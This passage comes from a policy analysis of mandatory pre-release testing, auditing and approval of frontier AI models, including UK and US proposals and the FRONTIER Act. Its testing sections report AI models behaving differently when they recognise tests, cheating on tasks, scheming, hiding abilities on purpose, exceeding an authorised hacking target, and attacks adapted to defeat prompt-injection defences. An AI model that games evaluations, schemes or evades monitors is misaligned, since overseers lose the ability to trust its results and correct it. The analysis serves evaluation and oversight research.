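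The reversal partly supports him, though. Britain regained permission in less than three weeks without any legal power, and a dispute over a new British law might have made the White House less cooperative. If British law had also required a test before sale in September, and Washington had objected to the test, Anthropic could have satisfied both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain.

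AISI's position remains fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warn that it relies on companies' goodwill. It has been clear since September that AISI also relies on the goodwill of the American government. A British statute could end its reliance on the companies' goodwill, but not on the American government's.

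### Would companies really leave?

A company that leaves a country to avoid a testing law gives up its sales there. Suppose a company makes £300 million a year in Britain and £100 million in Australia, and a testing law would cost it £15 million a year in each. It would be much better off complying in both countries, so a threat to leave either one would be weak. Australia would have less bargaining power than Britain because testing costs about the same in a small market as in a large one.

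A threat to release new models late is easier to believe. The company could keep selling its older model in Britain and hold back the new one for three months. If that cost it £10 million in sales, it might still prefer the delay to giving a foreign government an early copy without safeguards. British businesses would compete against foreign rivals with better tools during that time. This would harm them, but much less than the loss of all frontier models that Reynolds's warning brings to mind.

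Australia has passed a law despite a technology company's threat to withdraw a product. In January 2021 Google said it would withdraw its search engine if Australia passed a law to make it pay news publishers. Google kept the search engine there and signed deals with publishers. Facebook blocked news in Australia that February, but restored it about a week later after the government agreed to amend the law. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news there and kept it blocked for years. News was worth little to Meta, so it could drop news without leaving the country.

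Italy's experience with ChatGPT is closer to the present case. In March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop handling Italians' personal data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy information and age checks. Italy acted alone, but under a privacy law shared across the EU, so OpenAI could expect the same demands from other member states if it refused.

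Market access gives a government no leverage over a developer that sells nothing in its market. The Commons committee worries in particular about Chinese open-weight models, which are easy for British firms to adopt but hard for anyone to control. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for free would lose little if Britain banned it from selling there. AISI could test the model without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but only after the weights were published.

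### Relying on another country's tests

A smaller country could avoid much of the conflict through mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. Companies would face fewer demands, and fewer people would handle unprotected models. Countries with little expertise would benefit most. Australia, for example, announced its AI safety institute only in November 2025, two years after Britain.

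The obvious choice is to rely on American tests, but that is hard because CAISI keeps most of its results private and the federal review framework is secret. American agencies also look for dangers to the United States, and may not check whether a model could help someone attack an Australian hospital. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which Mills says raised concerns about their independence.

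In aviation, countries rely on foreign tests but can overrule them. Most depend heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of Boeing's designs. But after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, Britain and Australia grounded the plane a day before the United States did. They could do so because each had legal authority over its own airspace. Britain has no equivalent power over an AI model, even if AISI finds a danger that American testers missed. Blocking a model in Britain would also protect the country less than grounding a plane does, since people abroad could still use the model against British targets.

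### Testing together

Institutes can also test a model jointly, as the American and British ones did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If all eleven institutes, counting AISI, tested a model separately for two weeks each, one after another, the tests would take 22 weeks, while a joint test might take three.

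A group of countries would also have more bargaining power than any one of them. A company might accept a late launch in Australia, but one in Britain, Japan, France and Australia together would hurt its business far more, giving it a reason to press the US government to allow the test. The group still couldn't override American export controls, and its members would have to agree on what to test and who could see the results.

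So far, joint testing has been easiest when the testers needed nobody's consent. The institutes' international network chose Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published, for its first joint exercise in November 2024. Getting the whole group access to an unreleased model would be harder, particularly if the White House again wanted American agencies to go first.

Britain hopes to make progress through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the talks end, according to Business Quarter. The Commons committee wants a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

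Britain's Parliament could pass a testing law now but have it take effect only once several other countries, perhaps including Australia and Japan, have adopted matching rules. This would answer much of Reynolds's objection to acting alone, although other governments would then decide when the British law took effect.

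## Can tests before release support a decision to allow or block a model?

Tests are better evidence for blocking a model than for allowing it. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, it clearly has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful ability.

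Reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model's safety documents on the forum LessWrong, mostly accepts OpenAI's finding that the model crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. But it argues that OpenAI hasn't justified some of its claims about what the model can't do, including the claim that the model can't hide messages in ordinary text.

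### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model's score depends partly on how much work the testers let it do. Testers usually limit this work with a budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points to scores. On a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points.

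The hacking result matters most to a regulator. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget could probably get more out of them than the study measured. Newer models also made better use of large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what the latest models can do.

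Simple testing mistakes can hide much of a model's ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The test limited each answer to five tokens, but the service running the model rejected any limit below 16. All 2,189 questions produced error messages, and the scoring program treated stray letters in those messages as answers. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%. A careful tester would have noticed this error because random guessing would have scored higher than 0.3%, but an error that cut the score to 50% would be much harder to spot.

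Realistic tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark would need serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 of these flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, not including the cost of running the models.

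### Models that recognise a test

Models are getting better at telling a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it then behaves differently.

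Some models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal calculations to make them more or less aware of being tested. Making Qwen3 less aware raised the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks in realistic scenarios from about 20% to 42%. The same change lowered QwQ's rate from 36% to 29%. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well to pass, or may do something harmful because it believes nothing real is at stake.

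Recent results are just as mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

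*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for made a significant difference, while telling it only that it was in a test did not. A wrong guess about the purpose can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, in *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, one model suspected a test and considered refusing a hazardous instruction to pour something, but it decided that it was probably expected to pour, and did.

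Developers can look for this problem inside a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had influenced a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A regulator would need to know whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, but the company gave little indication of either.

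*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) works out how such a gap affects a safety claim. Suppose a model schemes against its developer in 5% of tests, and the highest acceptable rate is 10%. The model appears to pass, but if it schemes 20 percentage points less often when it recognises a test, the real rate is 25%. Running the same test more times would only measure the 5% more precisely. The tests would still show that the model can scheme, but they might not show that it rarely does.

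Some evaluators already decline to draw conclusions they can't support. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found none that started doing so unprompted, but it qualified the result because models increasingly recognise tests.

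### What a thousand clean trials show

Even if a test is realistic and the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, a clean result doesn't rule out dangerous failures. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials and see none. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.997^1000). Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, they divide three by the number of clean trials.

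If people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 means 300,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 30 |
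| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need to run 300 million trials without a failure, the same number as in three days of use by all the model's users.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 50 versions of each of 20 questions, they may have learned little more than they would have from 20 trials, and the upper bound for 20 trials with no failures is about 14%.

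After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is a large improvement, but 100 clean runs, for example, would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

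### Attackers choose their inputs

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use. That may be roughly true of accidents, but attackers look for inputs that make a model fail. Suppose a phrase that defeats a model's safeguards appears in one of every 10 million ordinary requests. A test of 1,000 ordinary requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Once an attacker finds the phrase, they can use it in every request and post it online.

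*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested a detector that looks for hijacking instructions hidden in web pages. The detector blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages. But when attackers could revise a page and try again up to 64 times, they succeeded on 84% of 1,024 tasks, compared with 94% without the detector. After eight tries, they had succeeded on 60% with the detector and 79% without it. The detector made attacks slower and more expensive, but it stopped few attackers who kept trying.

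Attackers can also design an attack around a particular defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time against one kind of agent protected by a defence called SnapGuard, and 80.6% of the time after the researchers adapted them to SnapGuard. A regulator that had approved the agent based on the first figure would have badly underestimated its vulnerability to attackers who had studied SnapGuard.

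Safeguards can improve a great deal without becoming unbreakable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain malicious requests. Many criminals will give up or choose another tool if an attack takes weeks instead of an afternoon.

### Changes after release

People keep building new tools around a model after its release. AISI compared models with only basic software around them to agents using the best software developed by outsiders. On a software engineering benchmark in late 2024, the outside software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether such software had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

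The company can change the product too. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to expand access and introduce less restrictive safeguards for cybersecurity work within weeks. A test of the launch version wouldn't show how well the looser safeguards work. A testing law therefore has to specify which updates need a new test. If every update needed one, a company that discovered a jailbreak might have to leave it unfixed for weeks while testers examined the fix.

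### Harm before release

Some harm happens before any release test, and a test can cause it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking ability, and Hugging Face contained it five days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. After incidents like this, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

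*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company's internal use of AI also affects its later releases, because the company may use its best model to help build the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that companies may start keeping more of their best models to themselves for a competitive advantage. A rule that applied only at release would then miss those models.

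Testing can start before a model is ready for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes an alignment test that can block GPT-6 Astra and similar models from internal use. Some evaluators told Axios that outsiders should also test models during training. But further training can change the model, so an early result can't replace a test of the finished version.

### Choosing a pass mark

A regulator could refuse any model that testers manage to jailbreak. Officials demanded something close to this for Fable 5 in June. The rule would block nearly every model, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The models that passed would mostly be ones whose testers gave up too soon, so companies would want testers who didn't try very hard.

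A regulator could instead allow any model that is no more dangerous than those already available. A good argument for this rule is that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But if the regulator treated a 10% increase in risk as too small to matter and each new model became the standard for the next, the permitted risk would be 2.6 times as high after ten releases. A single careless release of an open-weight model could also permanently lower the standard for every developer.

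Comparing a model with its predecessor has a similar weakness. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra is also better at hacking. If a new model's safeguards halve the number of successful jailbreaks but each one does four times as much damage, the expected harm doubles.

A better rule for misuse would set a fixed standard for how much effort the safeguards must withstand and how much an attacker could gain by breaking them. For example, a regulator could require that a team of experts be unable to get serious help from the model with an attack on a power grid after 500 hours of trying. The number would be partly arbitrary, and the regulator would have to raise it as attackers got better tools. But a company would know what standard to meet, and a minor jailbreak wouldn't block a release.

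No pass mark of this kind can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a release that would earn a company $200 million, society would lose if the chance of a $50 billion disaster was above 0.8%. A regulator would need about 370 comparable releases without a disaster to show from past releases alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance was lower. It will never have that many, so it has to rely on an argument about how a disaster could happen and what would prevent it.

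### Thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. It is a good use of tests because they can show that a model has crossed it. Crossing the threshold doesn't have to mean a ban. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after strengthening its protections against harmful hacking.

A score below a threshold is weaker evidence than a score above it, because a model that scores 45% with a small budget might pass 50% with a larger one. A company should therefore act before its model reaches a dangerous level. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report how scores change with the budget instead of a single score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, a regulator should assume that the model can do more than the test showed.

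A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model can't cause a certain harm, that safeguards would prevent it from doing so, or that it wouldn't do so even if it could.

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, applies the argument from inability to the company's Gemini models. To scheme successfully, a model would have to understand its situation and get around the people and systems watching it. If it fails tests of both skills, it very likely can't scheme successfully once released. Testers can check for these skills without having to think of every possible scheme.

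This argument no longer works once models pass the tests. The company then has to show that its safeguards are strong enough or that the model has no tendency to scheme, and the second claim is very hard to support if the model can recognise tests. A model already good at deception could also fail the tests on purpose. AISI found that models could sometimes hide their abilities when asked to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence of models trying this unprompted.

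A regulator can use a safety case to see where the evidence is weak, although the case doesn't make that evidence stronger. The regulator can ask what would happen if one assumption were false, which is hard to do with a table of scores. But the company writes the case and wants it to succeed, so the regulator needs enough expertise to find what the company left out.

### Staged release and monitoring

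Real use can provide far more trials than a test. Suppose a company first releases a model to 100,000 people who each use it ten times a day. After 30 days, they have used it 30 million times. If none of those uses caused a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10 million, or ten failures a day at 100 million uses a day. After only 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound would be 300,000 failures a day.

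A limited release works only if the company notices every failure and the early users resemble the later ones. Vetted partners probably include few criminals, so a limited release reveals more about accidents than about misuse. It also exposes early users to whatever the tests missed.

Monitoring after release can show where the tests went wrong. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between its tests and real use. But monitoring helps only if the company can still act on what it finds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore calls for continued monitoring of models that a company hosts, and for testing before release when nobody will control the model afterwards, as with open weights. Decisions about open-weight models have to rely most on a clean test result, even though that result is no more reliable for those models.

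### Do these limits count against mandatory testing?

A test is equally accurate whether or not a law requires it. If 1,000 trials without a failure are too few for a regulator to call a model safe, they are also too few for the company. People who oppose mandatory testing because the science is immature should be equally sceptical when a company cites its own tests to justify a launch.

A law could reduce some of the limits of pre-release testing. It could guarantee testers enough time and computing power, and require tests before risky internal use. It could also give testers deeper access, which Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues is necessary now that models can recognise tests that examine them only from the outside. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends that policymakers set standards for outsiders' access and ensure that models'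 reasoning stays readable to humans. Companies can provide all of this voluntarily, and some provide part of it, but without a law a reluctant company can refuse.

A law that named particular benchmarks could make the tests worse, because companies would have a reason to train their models to pass them, and the benchmarks might be out of date before legislators could replace them. Legislators can avoid both problems by leaving the choice of tests to an expert body that keeps some of them secret.

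If a test wrongly flags a model as dangerous, the company can dismiss the result under voluntary testing, but an approval regime could keep a useful model off the market for months. A false pass is dangerous under both systems, and perhaps more so when a government issues it, because customers may then take fewer precautions.

The limits of these tests are therefore mainly a reason for companies and regulators not to treat a pass as sufficient grounds for release. They are a much weaker objection to requiring tests, because the dangers that testers find are usually real. A serious finding can justify holding a model back until the company fixes the problem, but a clean result supports, at most, a limited release that the company can still reverse.

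## What would mandatory testing, auditing or approval consist of?

Most recent American proposals would require AI companies to undergo outside examination but would not give anyone a routine power to stop a release. The leading bill in Congress would, however, let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for audits. Their auditors would go further than those in Illinois by judging a company's practices against outside standards as well as its own. The plan covers misuse, unintended behaviour by models, and theft of weights or data. It also covers social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the California and New York laws leave out.

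The auditors would examine the company as a whole, because an accurate report about one model can still give a false impression of its developer. The company may have a riskier model in internal use. It may loosen a filter after the audit, or connect a model that was safe in conversation to tools that let it act. It may protect its public service well but store the weights carelessly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

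The plan's four levels of assurance differ in how long the auditor stays and what the auditor sees:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some company documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
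| 2 | Months | Some of the model's workings; samples of training logs; records of release decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | The internals of every model; any system, process or decision | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
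| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and the computing hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A first-level auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June was roughly of this kind. A second-level auditor would rerun some of the company's own tests, to check whether it had reported only the flattering results, and confirm that customers are using the same model the auditor examined. A third-level auditor could say whether the company had secretly carried out any large training runs. The fourth level is for cases where nobody is willing to trust the company at all, such as a treaty between the United States and China. It would include unannounced inspections and rewards for employees who report hidden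 computing.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer, and the second level soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the third might become possible in early 2027 if large investments began quickly. A law passed now could therefore require audits that catch carelessness, but those audits would not reliably catch fraud. Several of Brundage's many co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as expertise.

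### Access, expiry and payment

Under the plan, auditors would run their tests in a secure environment that protects the company's secrets and prevents the company from seeing the tests, since it could otherwise train its next model to pass them. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. An independent mediator would handle disagreements like OpenAI's recent dispute with Apollo over the scope of Apollo's assignment.

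Auditors would state the conditions each favourable conclusion depends on, such as a particular model version and set of filters, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. Once or twice a year, they would review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. A new release or a serious accident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor smaller changes between reviews. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require another review by an auditor.

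Auditor independence is harder to arrange. The plan bars lead auditors from owning shares in the company, requires a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and says no auditor should depend heavily on one client. Other fields often limit one client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's revenue. But there are few frontier developers, and an auditor whose only clients were six of them, each paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its revenue from each, which is above both limits.

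Letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated trouble in other industries, even where payment didn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards another way of paying auditors, and would bar the audited company from paying at the third level. A public body could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. The plan also calls for a body to inspect the auditors themselves, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed.

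### Private auditors with government licences

Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, has proposed two versions of a system in which private bodies examine AI companies and the government supervises those bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a voluntary version. A company could ask an authorised private body to certify that it met a high standard of care. People harmed by someone else's misuse of a certified company's models could not sue the company under tort law. Several private bodies would compete, so that different methods of checking could be tried and compared.

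Certification would have to be strict to make up for the weaker threat of lawsuits. In the earlier example of a $200 million release, the company gained if the risk of disaster was below 4%. If protection from lawsuits halved its share of the harm, it would gain at any risk below 8%, while society would still lose at any risk above 0.8%. A lax certificate would therefore leave the public worse off than no certificate. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among the private bodies, which would otherwise have a reason to be lenient to attract companies.

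Ball's June 2026 version of the proposal, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, no longer requires offering companies liability protection in exchange for certification. The government could make certification compulsory for the largest companies, or reward it with legal protection or government contracts. Even if certification were voluntary, Ball expects that an uncertified company would struggle to find insurance or corporate customers. Separate bodies might specialise in hacking, biology and how companies use AI to build more AI.

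Ball prefers private auditors because they could pay salaries far above the government's, buy computing power quickly and invent new methods, such as continuous AI-assisted audits. He also thinks foreign governments would trust them more than an American agency. That last advantage is uncertain, since the American government would license the auditors.

At first the auditors would mainly check whether companies followed their own safety frameworks, a weakness Ball acknowledges. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the companies are best placed to try. After a few years, auditors who had worked inside several companies might know enough to write a common standard. This is a reasonable way to begin, but until a common standard exists, a company could pass its audit by promising little. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he published this version,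 and he disclosed the connection.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Both versions apply to companies rather than to individual models, for reasons that Ball and Ramakrishnan explain. A threshold based on training compute misses small but capable models such as o1-mini, and it is hard to measure. A regulator would have to decide whether to count work repeated after a training run crashes, and whether to count the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the answers that kept it below, and officials might spend their time checking its calculations. Future models may also keep learning after release, perhaps differently for each user, which would make it unclear what counts as "the model". Annual spending on AI is easier to find in a company's accounts, and American law already regulates banks and insurers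 as companies because their products change so fast.

As training gets cheaper, a small company could eventually build a model as dangerous as today's best while staying below a spending threshold. A release decision also still concerns a particular model, so whoever examines the company has to test that model too. Company-based regulation works best for choosing which companies to examine and letting the examiner look at everything they do.

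### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. According to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call, it would have required licensed private bodies to check the largest developers twice a year, with the results going to CAISI, and set fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the checks as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois audit.

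On 23 July the two introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a risk report by the time it releases such a model, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an auditor each year to check that it complies.
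- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate.

The bill would close some of the gaps in state law. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so companies would probably have had to report more of the accidents of 2026. The revenue threshold for large developers is far below California's, but a well-funded company with no customers would still escape the middle tier. The bill also keeps a minimum compute threshold in addition to the spending ones, which officials could raise but not lower. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

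The verification organisation would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its potential catastrophic harms, given the likelihood and size of each. The $200 million release would fail this test at a 1% risk of disaster and pass easily at 0.1%. No auditor can measure these probabilities precisely, so two competent organisations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

These organisations would report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, which would make it hard for a company to soften a report before the department sees it. They would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including systems for internal use. The company would choose a licensed organisation, and the bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the department.

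An organisation could lose its licence if it missed a serious weakness in a model it had verified, which gives it a reason to be thorough. But it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, usually even those alleging careless work. A company that received an unfavourable assessment would have to explain what it planned to do, but the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting the advice and doesn't require the company to delay a release.

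### An emergency power with limits

If a verification organisation decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. With or without such a referral, the secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. As in California's law, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

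The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, which doesn't require the disaster itself to be imminent. A secretary could therefore argue that any available model with a "foreseeable and material" chance of causing such harm poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

A first order could last up to 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. To continue after the first order, he would need a written finding that included the supporting facts. A final order would expire after 90 days, and he could renew it only with a new finding. In each order, he would have to state what the danger was and what would end it. Anthropic received few of these protections in June.

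The company could ask for a hearing within ten days of the first order and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. The secretary would have to share the information he relied on and show that it justified the order. But his department would run the hearing, and no court could review the matter, except for constitutional claims, until he issued a final order. A suspension as short as Anthropic's 18 days could therefore begin and end without a judge considering whether it was justified. The secretary could also issue the first order without a technical assessment.

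The bill would make this procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent a repeat of June, but the wording would still allow one. A future secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as Howard Lutnick did, say that the decision had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and use export controls again.

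In exchange for these federal rules, states could no longer impose or enforce their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would block. The block has no end date, unlike the three-year one in the June draft. State attorneys general could still receive the reports and sue companies under the federal law.

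### Federal testers and the companies' own proposals

A bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government do the testing itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a programme in the Energy Department, which already employs nuclear weapons scientists and runs some of the world's most powerful computers. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

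The bill would make testing compulsory, but a company that cooperated fully could still release a model that had done badly. The department would, however, have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could propose licensing. Officials would learn about the models directly, whereas the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves that to private organisations. But one government programme could then access several companies' model weights, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

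OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in early June, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders; *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses it. Anthropic has said that a statutory process should let the government block unsafe releases, which goes further than the routine testing in either bill. Ball reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all indicated support for private auditors under government supervision, though not for every detail of his plan. He compares them to cryptocurrency companies, many of which came to prefer clear rules after unpredictable treatment under President Biden. Companies that already publish frameworks and admit outside evaluators would also find it easier than most rivals to adapt to such a system.

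### Prospects after the elections

None of this is law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Later that month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. In late November, Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026) reported that committees were competing for control of the subject. By then Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

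Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed by then expire and must be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The block on state laws may be the hardest part to keep. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A Democratic majority could pass a stricter bill, but if Trump vetoed it, they would need many Republican votes to override him.

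### The choices compared

| Choice | Brundage and colleagues | Ball's June 2026 scheme | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developers with models no more than a year behind the best | The largest AI companies | Training compute, then revenue and spending |
| Timing | Regular reviews, extra ones after major changes, and automatic monitoring | Possibly continuous | Reports at least every six months; no wait before release |
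| Access | Depends on the level of assurance | Enough to examine internal decisions | Whatever is reasonably necessary, including staff and systems |
| Who appoints and pays the auditor | Independent of the company where possible; research needed on payment | Licensed private bodies; payment left open | The company appoints a licensed organisation; the department writes the funding rules |
| Result of a bad finding | A critical report to the board and sometimes regulators | Loss of certification | A report to the government; an emergency order in extreme cases |
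| Time limits | Conclusions lapse when conditions change | None set | 45 days for a first order, 90 for a final one |
| Appeal | The company can correct facts; a mediator settles disputes over access | None set | A departmental hearing, then a federal court |

An approval regime would also need to specify what happens if officials miss their deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new drug if the government did not act within 60 days. A later rule required explicit approval. A short-staffed agency would allow the release of dangerous models under the first rule and delay safe ones under the second.

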